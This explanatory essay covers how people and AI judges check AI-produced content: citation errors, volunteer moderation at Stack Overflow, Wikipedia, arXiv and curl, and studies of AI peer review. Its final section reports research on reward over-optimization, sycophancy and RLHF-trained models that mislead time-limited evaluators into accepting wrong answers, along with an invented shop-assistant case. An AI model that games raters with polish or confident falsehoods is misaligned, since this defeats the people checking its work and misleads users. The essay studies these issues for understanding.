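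A real reference can do as much harm as an invented one if it does not support the sentence that cites it. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) calls this a *quotation error*. Long before ChatGPT, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) combined 28 studies and estimated that 25.4% of quotations in medical journals contained some error and 11.9% a major one. That major error rate is about 44 times Zhao and colleagues' estimate for invented references in PMC. The two figures come from different periods and methods, but they would have to be very wrong for invented references to be the more common problem.

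It is unclear whether AI has made quotation errors more or less frequent. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity, told Retraction Watch that inaccurate, biased or incomplete AI-generated citations are the "bigger and more important problem" and that researchers are far from being able to detect them. RefChecker and the tools in Kim and colleagues' test check only whether a work exists and whether its details are right, so they are not meant to catch these problems.

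To catch a quotation error, an evaluator has to open the cited paper, find the relevant passage and understand it well enough to compare it with the claim. This takes longer than searching for a title and often requires expertise. Search Arena's voters did not seem to do it even when the source was a web page one click away. An author whose fake reference gets flagged can also swap in a real paper on the same subject without reading it, and the new reference will pass every automated check of this kind.

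## The cost of checking: volunteer moderators on open platforms

*Checking cost* is the time and expertise that an evaluator needs to decide whether a piece of work is correct. AI has made it very easy to write an answer, an article or a bug report, but somebody still has to check it. On open platforms, where anyone can post, volunteer moderators do much of this checking.

An error can get through because a moderator checked the post and didn't recognise the mistake, or because nobody had time to check. Better training or more expertise would help with the first problem, while the second calls for more moderators, fewer posts or quicker checks.

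Platforms have two kinds of evaluator. Members vote for good posts, which moves them up the page and often earns their authors reputation points. Moderators remove posts and suspend their authors. When members vote for a wrong answer, some of them probably found it convincing, but a wrong answer may stay online only because no moderator read it.

### When there are more posts than checks

As an illustration, suppose a site's moderators have ten hours a day between them and need 20 minutes to check a post. The share of posts they can check is

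share checked = (hours × 60) ÷ (minutes per check × posts)

The moderators can check 30 posts a day. That is 30% of posts if members write 100 a day but only 10% if they write 300, even though the moderators' judgement is the same in both cases.

The next table assumes that moderators pick posts at random and that unchecked posts stay up. The baseline moderators accept 30% of the wrong posts they check, like the baseline judge in the earlier examples.

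| Posts a day | Share checked | Wrong posts removed by baseline moderators | Wrong posts removed by perfect moderators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | 21% | 30% |
| 300 | 10% | 7% | 10% |

At 300 posts a day, 93% of the errors stay up. Gullibility explains little of this, since moderators with perfect judgement would still leave 90% up. Halving the time per check would help more, because the baseline moderators would then remove 14% of the errors, compared with 10% for perfect judgement at the current speed. arXiv's moderators do not normally look references up, and they let through an estimated 78.8% of invented references.

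Members can flag suspicious posts, so real moderators don't choose what to check at random. Flags should raise the share of errors that moderators find, but they help least with plausible errors, because a member has to notice something wrong before flagging a post.

### Stack Overflow bans AI answers

Stack Overflow's moderators faced this problem within days of ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. On 5 December, the moderators who had been on duty over the weekend banned AI-generated posts. They called the ban temporary because they did not think they had the right to impose a permanent one, but it was still in force in July 2026.

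Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2026) cites both kinds of failure. ChatGPT's answers were often wrong but looked like they might be good, so readers needed expertise to find the errors. They were also very easy to produce, and people posted thousands of them without checking them. The volume "effectively swamped our volunteer-based quality curation infrastructure". The moderators did not publish an error rate, but Kabir and colleagues later found incorrect information in about half of the ChatGPT answers they examined.

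Under the ban, moderators check whether AI wrote an answer instead of whether the answer is right, in effect treating AI authorship as a sign of error. The ban covers answers that a person wrote and had a chatbot reword, and moderators can punish users for AI posts that would otherwise be acceptable. They decided to deal with users rather than individual posts because suspending one person can prevent many bad answers.

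Such a rule creates a new kind of mistake, the removal of human work that looks like AI. In May 2023 Stack Exchange, the company that runs Stack Overflow and its sister sites, told moderators that it had studied the flaws of AI-detection software (Stack Exchange, 2023). It believed that moderators were probably removing many human posts and suspected that their methods were biased for or against people from particular countries. It then sharply restricted removals.

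Moderators and other volunteers went on strike on 5 June. They said the restrictions effectively banned nearly all moderation of AI content and would let false information spread. Stack Overflow moderators also denied that they had relied mainly on detection software. The dispute was partly about how the company had made its decision. *Why I’m signing the Stack Overflow strike letter* (2023) objects that the new policy broke the spirit of earlier agreements, which were meant to give moderators a say before they had to enforce new rules.

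The strike ended in August. Under the settlement, moderators could remove a post if it showed one strong sign of AI use or several weaker ones. The moderators asked the company not to publish the list of signs, according to a comment under the settlement post by Philippe (2023), a company representative. Secrecy makes the signs harder to evade, but it prevents outsiders from testing how often they point to the wrong person.

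Neither side could reliably tell how many removals were mistaken, because often only the person who posted an answer knows whether they wrote it. A wrongful accusation can do that person considerable harm. Stack Overflow's *What is this site’s policy on content generated by generative artificial intelligence* says that moderators will probably delete AI content along with any reputation it earned, and may suspend repeat offenders.

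The value of such a ban depends on the quality of the AI. Suppose that AI wrote 100 of a site's 1,000 answers, and that 80% of the 900 human answers are correct. Suppose also that moderators remove 80 of the AI answers and, by mistake, 45 of the human ones.

| Share of AI answers that are correct | Wrong answers removed | Correct answers removed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49 | 76 |
| 90% | 17 | 108 |

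The moderators are equally good at recognising AI text in both rows, but with the better model they remove about six correct answers for every wrong one. The table leaves out deterrence, which may matter more than the removals. Stack Overflow's moderators wanted people to post fewer AI answers, and a ban could achieve that even if moderators rarely caught anyone breaking it.

The company has since tried another approach on some sister sites. DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers* describes an experiment in which AI-written answers stay hidden until members have verified and edited them. Under this system, a shortage of volunteers delays good answers instead of leaving bad ones online, but members still need to be able to tell good answers from bad ones.

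### Wikipedia and arXiv put the burden on authors

Wikipedia's editors, who are also volunteers, have gradually made it easier to remove AI text. Wikipedia's page on large language models describes an informal social contract under which editors put enough effort into their contributions that others don't have to clean up after them. Pasting in a chatbot's output without reading it breaks that contract.

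In August 2025 the English-language Wikipedia adopted a rule for the "speedy deletion" of AI-generated articles that no human had reviewed. Deletion usually follows a discussion of about a week, but the new rule lets an administrator delete these articles at once. An editor quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* explained that being able to generate bogus content quickly is a problem if nobody can delete it just as quickly.

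The rule applies to articles with signs that nobody read the text, such as a chatbot's remarks to its user or references that do not exist. An administrator can check for these in minutes without knowing the subject. Editors also keep a list of stylistic signs, such as overused dashes and words like "moreover", but *How Wikipedia is fighting AI slop content* notes that these cannot be the only grounds for a speedy deletion. This protects people who write like a chatbot. It also means the rule catches careless users more easily than careful ones, and an article with real references and subtle errors may well survive.

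On 20 March 2026, Wikipedia's editors adopted a stricter guideline on writing articles with large language models. It prohibits using AI to generate or rewrite any article text, with exceptions that include suggested refinements to an editor's own writing. An earlier guideline had only told people not to generate new articles from scratch. More than 40 editors discussed the change and overwhelmingly supported it (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*). An editor quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* said that reports about AI had been overwhelming volunteers.

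By June 2026 Wikipedia also had a process called presumptive removal. If editors establish that someone has a history of using AI, they can assume that a series of that person's contributions breaks the rules. Any editor can then undo those changes without reviewing them, according to Wikipedia's page on presumptive removal of AI-generated content. Anyone who restores the text must check that the sources are reliable and support it, and rewrite it where necessary.

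Presumptive removal takes volunteers much less time than checking each edit. If a user has made 200 edits and each takes 20 minutes to check, a full review would take about 67 hours, while undoing them all might take one. But editors will also remove good work without reading it, and there may not be anyone who cares enough to restore a sound paragraph on an obscure subject.

Some evidence suggests that careful checks of AI text on Wikipedia are worth the trouble. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* describes checks by Wiki Education, a non-profit that helps students and academics edit the site. Its staff first focused on whether citations were real. When they compared suspected AI articles with the cited sources, they more often found real sources that did not contain the information attributed to them. This sample of suspect articles by newcomers doesn't show how accurate AI text on Wikipedia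 is in general.

arXiv chose a rule that doesn't require anyone to detect AI. On 31 October 2025 its computer science section announced that it would consider review articles and position papers, which argue for an opinion, only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. arXiv said that it was receiving too many such papers to assess and that AI had made them quick to write. *Attention Authors* (2025) presents the change as an update to moderation practice.

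Because the rule applies to everyone, moderators don't have to accuse any author of using AI. But it also holds back sound reviews by people who haven't found a publisher yet or don't want one. Peer reviewers now do the checking first, and they miss many errors too.

### Bug reports to curl

Curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet that runs on billions of devices. Its security team is the clearest case of evaluators who could recognise bad AI work but could not keep up with it. The team has seven members, some of whom can spare only about three hours a week. From 2019 the project ran a *bug bounty*, which paid outsiders for reporting genuine vulnerabilities, or flaws that an attacker could exploit. By July 2025 it had paid more than $90,000 for 81 of them.

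Then AI made it easy to write a report that looked serious. Daniel Stenberg, the founder and lead developer of curl, complained in *[Daniel's week] May 9, 2025* (2025) that such reports took little effort to submit but a lot to dismiss. In July, he estimated in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that about 20% of the year's reports were AI "slop" and only about 5% described genuine vulnerabilities. Three or four people each spent between half an hour and three hours on every report.

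Even if only three people spent half an hour on each report, the team needed 30 hours of work to find one genuine vulnerability. About three-quarters of the reports were neither genuine vulnerabilities nor recognisable AI slop. Stenberg suspected that AI had written some of those too, but many may have been ordinary human mistakes.

The curl project tried several ways to discourage bad reports. LWN, a news site about free software, describes a form that asked people to declare whether they had used AI. The form worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting that they had. Banned users could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough, and curl ended its bounty at the end of January 2026.

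The bad reports mostly stopped that spring, but ending the bounty may not have been the reason. In *[Daniel's week] March 13, 2026* (2026), Stenberg said it was too early to tell. Maintainers of other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, soon told him they too were getting more and better reports. Such a widespread change suggests that better AI tools caused much of the improvement.

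By April, about 15% of curl's reports described real vulnerabilities, which was roughly the same as before AI slop or slightly higher. Many of the rest identified ordinary bugs. Almost every reporter now used AI. By May, though, the team was receiving more than one report a day. The table compares the two periods, again assuming that three people spend half an hour on each report.

| | July 2025 | Spring 2026 |
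|---|---|---|
| Reports a week | About 2 | About 7 |
| Genuine vulnerabilities | About 5% | About 15% |
| Checking time per genuine vulnerability | 30 hours | 10 hours |
| Checking time per week | 3 hours | 10.5 hours |

Checking became three times as productive but still took more than three times as many hours. The table also leaves out the work that follows a correct report, when somebody has to write a fix, work out which versions are affected and publish a warning. Stenberg was spending almost all his days on security reports, and the project stopped accepting them for part of the summer.

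The pressure eased for a while. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 14, 2026*, reported few submissions and one new case of slop. But on 26 October the project began asking people to report minor vulnerabilities in public, so that more volunteers could help assess them. Public reports give attackers earlier notice of the flaws, a risk the project accepted because its maintainers were overloaded.

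Ignoring AI reports would not have been a good solution. In September, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic used the company's scanning service to find one of the worst curl vulnerabilities in years. In November, the same service sent curl 45 more alleged vulnerabilities. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the maintainers confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs, and one report had the problem backwards, so its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it described.

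Of these reports, 91% identified a real fault but only 11% identified a vulnerability, so the share that was correct depends on which standard is used. The maintainers had also become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability. They complained less about errors than about reports that were far too long and faults that no user had ever run into. Better models had reduced the number of plausible errors here, but experts still had to spend time on the reports.

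### Do communities reward wrong AI answers?

The policies at Stack Overflow, Wikipedia, arXiv and curl mostly show that volunteers received more material than they could check, and in several cases that much of it was poor. They do not show that communities preferred wrong AI content to correct human work. Stack Overflow's members voted overwhelmingly for the ban, and curl's team rejected the bad reports it received.

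There is much less evidence about members' votes. Stack Overflow removes reputation gained from AI answers, so it evidently expects some of those answers to have won votes, though some of them may have been correct. *Unraveling the Impact* used data from Stack Overflow and Reddit, a discussion site, to study how the ban affected the way people write and vote, but neither wording nor votes can show whether an answer was right.

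To test the claim, researchers would need a sample of AI and human answers, the votes each received, and experts who checked every answer without knowing its source. A small experiment by Kabir and colleagues comes closest. Its 12 participating programmers preferred the human answers overall. But the programmers were comparing answers for a study, and may have read more closely than someone who finds an answer on Stack Overflow, tries it and moves on.

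Interviews can help explain what moderators do, but not how many errors they miss. For *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (2023), Lloyd and colleagues interviewed 15 moderators of Reddit communities. Many of these communities had restricted AI content, partly for practical reasons and partly because members wanted to talk to other people. Without a reliable detector, moderators used rules of thumb that took time and were often inaccurate. They also knew only about the AI posts they had caught, a basic difficulty raised by the moderator quoted in the title. The study did not measure whether the AI posts were accurate.

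In the Community Notes system on the social network X, volunteers write short corrections or background notes for other users' posts. X displays a note only if enough raters find it helpful, including people who have usually disagreed with each other in the past. Since 2025, X has also allowed AI systems to write notes, which human raters judge in the same way.

Raters may well favor AI-written notes, because a model can easily write in the neutral, well-sourced style that appeals to people with different politics. A high helpfulness rating would not show that these notes are more accurate unless someone also checked them against the evidence. Agreement between political opponents protects against partisan bias, but both sides can miss the same plausible error. AI systems can also write far more notes than volunteers have time to rate, and X does not display even an accurate note if too few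 people have rated it.

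## Whether AI judges do better

Moderators and peer reviewers miss many errors because they run out of time. AI judges can read far more. In 2025 AAAI, a large conference on artificial intelligence, gave each of the 22,977 papers in its full review an extra review by an AI system. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that the system finished in less than a day and cost under $1 a paper. Many human reviewers also use AI, including 53% of those in a 2025 survey cited in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026). Developers use AI judges to label preference data and to grade other models' answers, so the judges' mistakes can affect what later models learn.

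An AI judge can look for specific errors, such as a wrong sum or a misquoted source, which a person can then confirm. It can also give an overall verdict, such as a score or a choice between two proposals, which is much harder to confirm. Skill at finding errors doesn't guarantee sound verdicts, because a verdict also depends on how much each error matters and on what the work contributes. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 look for objective mistakes in 2,500 published AI papers, and it flagged at least one in 99% of them. Rejecting every flagged paper would therefore mean rejecting almost all of them.

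### Finding planted errors

For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. Between March and June 2026, he gave the papers to several general-purpose models and two commercial reviewing tools, Refine.ink and Reviewer3. The table shows some of the results.

| System | Planted errors found | Comments made | Comments per planted error found |
|---|---|---|---|
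| GPT-5.5, high reasoning effort | 71 | 512 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 | 10.7 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 52 | 227 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36 | 200 | 5.6 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 | 4.2 |

The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. The BMJ's human reviewers found about 30% of the major errors in their test papers, but the errors and papers were different, so the figures can't be compared directly. Litvak's scores also depend on how hard he made the test. The models found his first set of errors too easily, so he replaced it with a harder one, partly by deleting important text instead of inserting mistakes.

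The systems that found the most errors also tended to make the most comments. A judge that objected to every sentence would find every planted error, and Litvak did not check whether the comments that matched no planted error were right. His results therefore show how many planted errors each system caught, but not how well it distinguishes errors from correct text. He also used an AI judge to decide which comments matched a planted error, and only spot-checked its decisions.

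In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) also measured false alarms. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant and included faulty equations, inconsistent numbers, misquoted sources and contradictions between the abstract and the text. They tested 12 systems, including their own, Skepthical, which reads the cited papers and uses software to check equations and numbers.

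In the next table, the short prompt is one sentence asking for a referee report, and the long prompt is 978 lines of instructions on what to check.

| System | Errors found, astrophysics | Errors found, machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, short prompt | 36.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long prompt | 53.3% | 72.2% |
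| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short prompt | 11.9% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long prompt | 37.3% | 51.1% |
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% |
| OpenReviewer-8B | 1.1% | 1.7% |

These results vary too widely to give a single answer to how well AI finds errors. OpenReviewer-8B, a small model trained on about 79,000 reviews from machine-learning conferences, found almost no errors even in machine-learning papers. Training it to write like a reviewer evidently did not enable it to find mistakes.

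Tools helped when the system used them. Zubeldia and colleagues also tested Claude Code, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.7, which could run programs and download papers. It ran no programs with the short prompt, but with the long prompt it wrote and ran its own checks and found 91% of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers, up from 42%. It never downloaded a cited paper, however, and found only 27% of the citation errors in the astrophysics papers, while Skepthical, which has to read the sources, found 47%. Skepthical did not have this advantage on the machine learning papers, possibly because the literature was already in the models' training data.

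### False alarms and minor mistakes

To measure false alarms, Zubeldia and colleagues gave every system the original papers, without planted errors. Skepthical raised 106 definite objections to the 15 astrophysics papers, and three were clearly false. Apart from two small open models, at most 9% of any system's objections were false in astrophysics, and at most 23% in machine learning.

These percentages are shares of the objections raised, so they can't be used to calculate d′, which requires the share of correct statements that each system wrongly objected to. AI models also did most of the checking. Objections to mathematics were by far the least reliable, with 30% false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, but Skepthical's own mathematics module determined which were false, which could favor Skepthical in the comparison.

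Bianchi and colleagues had people check all 316 of GPT-5's objections to 60 published papers in which it had reported at least one potentially serious mistake. They confirmed 263, or 83%, which leaves about one false alarm per paper. The researchers were checking their own tool, so independent reviewers might have been stricter. When the researchers planted 90 errors in papers they had helped to write, GPT-5 found 60% of them.

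GPT-5 reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper across the 2,500 papers. If 83% of these are real and the tool finds 60% of all mistakes, the true average is about 6.5. Most of the confirmed mistakes were minor, such as typos in formulas, and had no effect on the main results.

GPT-5 was fairly good at telling which mistakes mattered. The researchers judged 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes to be substantive, meaning the mistake could change some results or mislead a typical reader. GPT-5 had marked 62 of those as substantive, along with 14 of the other 177. Those rates give a d′ of about 2.0, slightly better than the baseline judge's in the earlier examples. However, the researchers were responding to GPT-5's explanation of each mistake, which may have influenced them.

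### The quality of AI criticism

Many useful criticisms don't concern objective errors. A reviewer may point out that an experiment lacks a control group or that the data don't support a broad conclusion. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from Nature and its sister journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and others from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The scientists spent 469 hours on the ratings and also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

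| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst human reviewer | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The models were wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more often important. Of the three models' leads over the best human in the last column, only GPT-5.2's is statistically significant.

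The format may have helped the models. They could make at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviewers had no limit. Kim, Yoon and colleagues consider this a handicap for the AI, but it may also have raised the models' averages by keeping out trivial points. The models also had to attach quotations and comments to each criticism, which could have made it look better supported. Significance is also difficult to judge, and two scientists rating the same criticism agreed on its significance only 60% of the time.

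The scientists' most common complaint, made 54 times, was that a model didn't know what was normal in the field. For example, GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper for not publishing everything needed to reproduce its analysis. The criticism was accurate, but an expert replied that researchers at CERN keep that material internally and that nobody expects them to publish it.

Another 37 comments concerned models reporting something as missing when it was in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 reported that a study of air pollution had not corrected a known bias in its data, but the paper described the correction over several lines and gave the equation. Seven of the 100 errors in Litvak's test escaped every system, and all seven were omissions. In one, he had removed a paper's statement that it reported all its measures. Models therefore seem to overlook real omissions as well as report ones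 that aren't there.

The models were more thorough than people at some tedious tasks. GPT-5.2 compared the formula in one paper with the paper's code and found that readers could not tell which version the researchers had used. The expert who rated this criticism was impressed and said that checking code takes too long to do regularly.

The AAAI trial was much larger, but it measured people's opinions of the reviews. Biswas and colleagues surveyed authors and reviewers and received 5,834 responses, each about a single review. On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents rated the AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human reviews for identifying technical errors. But they also thought the AI reviews were more likely to contain technical errors themselves and to overemphasize minor issues. Overall, 54% found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not.

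This survey measured how good the reviews seemed to respondents, who chose whether to take part and didn't have to verify the errors the AI reported. The AI reviews were visibly labeled, so opinions about AI in general could also have affected the ratings. Authors were more enthusiastic than reviewers. Only 14% of the reviewers and conference officials said the AI review had changed their view of the paper, and 49% said it had overlooked points a human would probably have caught.

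Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on 783 planted faults. It found 64% of them, while the same kind of model with a single prompt found 43%. It did best on faults in technical correctness, at 76%, and worst on faults in how a paper presented its significance, at 45%. One stage of the system had found 53% of the significance faults, but later stages left some of these out of the final review.

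### Scores for weak papers

The AAAI system gave no scores, so it provides no evidence about verdicts. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, examined scores in more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from three machine-learning conferences. They identified AI-assisted reviews by their vocabulary and estimated each paper's quality from the score in one human review, which they left out of the comparison.

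On a scale from 1 to 10, AI-assisted reviews scored weak papers about 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than other reviews did, but scored strong papers almost the same. Sharma and colleagues call this leniency. The pattern suggests that AI-assisted reviews are also worse at telling weak papers from strong ones, because a reviewer who was only more lenient would raise all scores by a similar amount. Part of the effect may come from who uses AI, since reviewers who are short of time may both rely on it more and read less carefully.

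At first, AI-assisted reviews also seemed to favor AI-assisted papers, by an extra 0.38 points. When Sharma and colleagues compared different reviews of the same paper, the difference fell to 0.10 points and was no longer statistically significant. It had appeared because AI-assisted papers were more common among weak submissions, and AI-assisted reviews gave weak submissions in general higher scores than other reviews did.

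Small differences in scores can affect decisions. According to *The AI Review Lottery* (2024), borderline submissions to ICLR 2024 were 4.9 percentage points more likely to be accepted if one of their reviews was AI-assisted.

Sharma and colleagues also had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, write complete reviews without human help. It gave almost every paper a 6 or a 7, whatever its quality. It was stricter when they gave it all the reviews of 230 papers and asked it to make the final decisions. It accepted 44 papers, all of which the conference had also accepted, but rejected 63 others that the conference had accepted. GPT-4o separated good papers from bad ones much better when it had people's assessments to work from. Newer models may give more varied scores. Changing only a paper's presentation can also change an AI reviewer's score.

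### Choosing between proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points.

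Claude Fable 5, the best model in the August 2026 test, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs of proposals. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree on 77%. Each model's margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so even Fable 5 was only just distinguishable from guessing. Its agreement rose to 69% on 74 pairs in which the two proposals addressed different questions.

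Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. The test had too few pairs to rank the models reliably, but being strong at other tasks does not seem to guarantee good judgement of research proposals.

A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had made enough effort. The reader estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 did little reasoning and could not search the web. A model with more time and better tools might do better.

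TASTE also measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong. In Si and colleagues' experiment, reviewers' scores for research ideas poorly predicted how the finished projects scored. A model that disagreed with the experts in TASTE could occasionally be right, but someone would have to carry out the proposed research to find out.

Models also have trouble judging their own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. Such tasks include planning research projects and graphic design (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). None of the six met the standard that Epoch expects of its staff, and models preferred their own output to better human work.

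This is compatible with Sharma and colleagues' finding that AI-assisted reviews show little or no favoritism toward AI-assisted papers. Those reviewers were people using AI, and they seldom judged text written by the exact model they used. A model that judges its own work may also repeat the mistake it made while producing it. If it wrongly treats a shallow analysis as sufficient, it will probably write one and then approve it.

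### Adding more AI judges

A second judge helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. Together, Litvak's systems found 93 of the 100 planted errors, 22 more than the best system alone. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so the gain came from using different systems.

Even so, the systems tended to miss the same errors. Litvak lists results for 11 systems, which each missed between 29% and 70% of the errors. If the misses had been independent, the chance of an error escaping all of them would have been

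0.29 × 0.34 × … × 0.70 ≈ 0.00015

That is about one error in 6,500, but seven in 100 went undetected. Some errors are harder than others for every system to catch, and adding more judges of the same kind won't help much with those. Pooling also adds to the checking. The six entries in Litvak's results table account for more than 2,000 comments on ten papers.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues found a similar overlap in criticism. They compared each criticism in one review with each criticism in another review of the same paper. When both reviewers were AI models, 20.9% of the pairs made the same point about the same part of the paper, about six times the 3.4% when both were human. The limit of five criticisms exaggerates this difference, because two short lists of main points are more likely to match than two long lists. AI reviews had about four criticisms on average and human reviews about nine.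 After adjusting for length, the overlap was about three times as high between AI models, with each AI criticism matching roughly 0.9 criticisms in another model's review and each human criticism matching roughly 0.3 in another person's.

AI reviewers overlapped much less with people. A single AI reviewer made 27% of the criticisms that a given human reviewer made, about the same as a second human would. About a quarter of the AI criticisms had no human counterpart, and 82% of those were correct, so adding one AI reviewer to a human panel can contribute new, mostly correct points. Three AI reviewers together made only 46% of the human criticisms, so replacing the whole panel with them would lose more than half.

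AI judges currently help most in telling sound work from weak work when they can check a claim against something outside the text, such as a calculation, a program or a cited paper. They are much less dependable at judging what a paper leaves out, what a field considers normal and which of two ideas is better. Asking several models may not help with these questions. If they all score weak papers too generously, the average will be too generous too, and their agreement may make it look more reliable than it is.

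## What training on human preferences does to the gap

Training on raters' approval may not always widen the gap between what seems right and what is right. Many people conclude that it must, because a model that learns to please raters will learn to sound correct, but this argument depends on several premises, at least one of which is sometimes false.

### The argument in premises

1. Raters' votes depend partly on cues, such as length or tone, and not only on correctness.
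2. A reward model that learns to predict those votes also learns to score the cues.
3. Training moves the language model towards whatever raises its score most cheaply.
4. Cues are cheaper to improve than correctness.

If all of these hold, approval can rise without any gain in correctness.

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, the same method that arenas use to rank models, but apply it to individual answers:

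P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x)

Here r_A and r_B are the scores the reward model gives the two answers. During training, the developer adjusts the reward model to minimize the average of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all recorded votes. Correctness does not appear in the formula. If voters favor longer answers, as Search Arena's did, a reward model can predict their votes better by giving longer answers higher scores.

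As an invented example, suppose that being correct adds 1.0 to an answer's score and being polished adds 1.5.

| Answer | Score | Chance of beating a plain right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain and wrong | 0 | 27% |
| Plain and right | 1.0 | 50% |
| Polished and wrong | 1.5 | 62% |
| Polished and right | 2.5 | 82% |

When two answers are equally polished, these raters choose the right one 73% of the time. But they prefer a polished wrong answer to a plain right one in 62% of comparisons.

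Researchers had evidence for parts of this argument before anyone tested all of it on people. In 2022 Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. As they optimized a language model against one of the smaller models, its answers scored higher and higher on that model, but their scores on the large model rose at first and then fell. This is known as *reward over-optimization*. Wen and colleagues describe a 2023 case in which a language model trained with a reward model based on Stack Exchange upvotes learned to write longer and worse answers.

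Also in 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues reported that people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. But when the researchers tested whether a model could mislead people, they explicitly told it to be deceptive.

### When being right is the easiest way to win

In the example, the highest-scoring answer is both polished and right. Training should therefore favor wrong answers only when the model can't easily produce right ones, or when right answers would be less polished.

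Suppose the model starts out with 50% of its answers right and 20% of them polished.

| | Right | Polished | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 20% | 0.8 |
| After training, if only polish can improve | 50% | 100% | 2.0 |
| After training, if both can improve | 90% | 100% | 2.4 |

In the middle row, the score more than doubles without any gain in correctness. In the last row, every answer is already polished, so the model can raise its score further only by being right more often. The polish makes each remaining wrong answer harder to catch, but there are far fewer of them.

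In the worst case, honesty lowers the score. An AI shop assistant may have to choose between saying that the records don't mention a feature and confidently claiming that the product has it. If the honest answer scores 1.0 and the confident one 1.5, training will make the assistant less truthful.

If the raters checked answers carefully enough that polish was worth only 0.5, a plain right answer would beat a polished wrong one 62% of the time. To predict what training will do, we need to know what the model can find out, what the raters can check, and how much they care about each feature.

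### An experiment with evaluators short of time

Wen and colleagues (ICLR 2025) tested the argument on real evaluators, using two tasks. In the first, based on the QuALITY dataset, a model read a question about a long passage, chose one of two answers and argued for it. In the second, based on the APPS dataset, a model wrote a program to solve a problem.

For the questions, 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but it averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take around 15 minutes to read in full. For the programs, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes each and could run the code on their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

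The researchers trained the models with three rewards, two for questions and one for programs. One reward model for questions was task-specific and imitated people who had evaluated similar arguments without a time limit. The other was general and learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena. There weren't enough human evaluations of programs to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. They chose two tests because evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. This reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

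Correctness barely changed with any of the rewards, but the evaluators approved more outputs and made more mistakes.

| Reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong outputs accepted | Estimated d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 0.4 → −0.4 |
| Questions, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 0.5 → 0.1 |
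| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | 0.9 → 0.3 |

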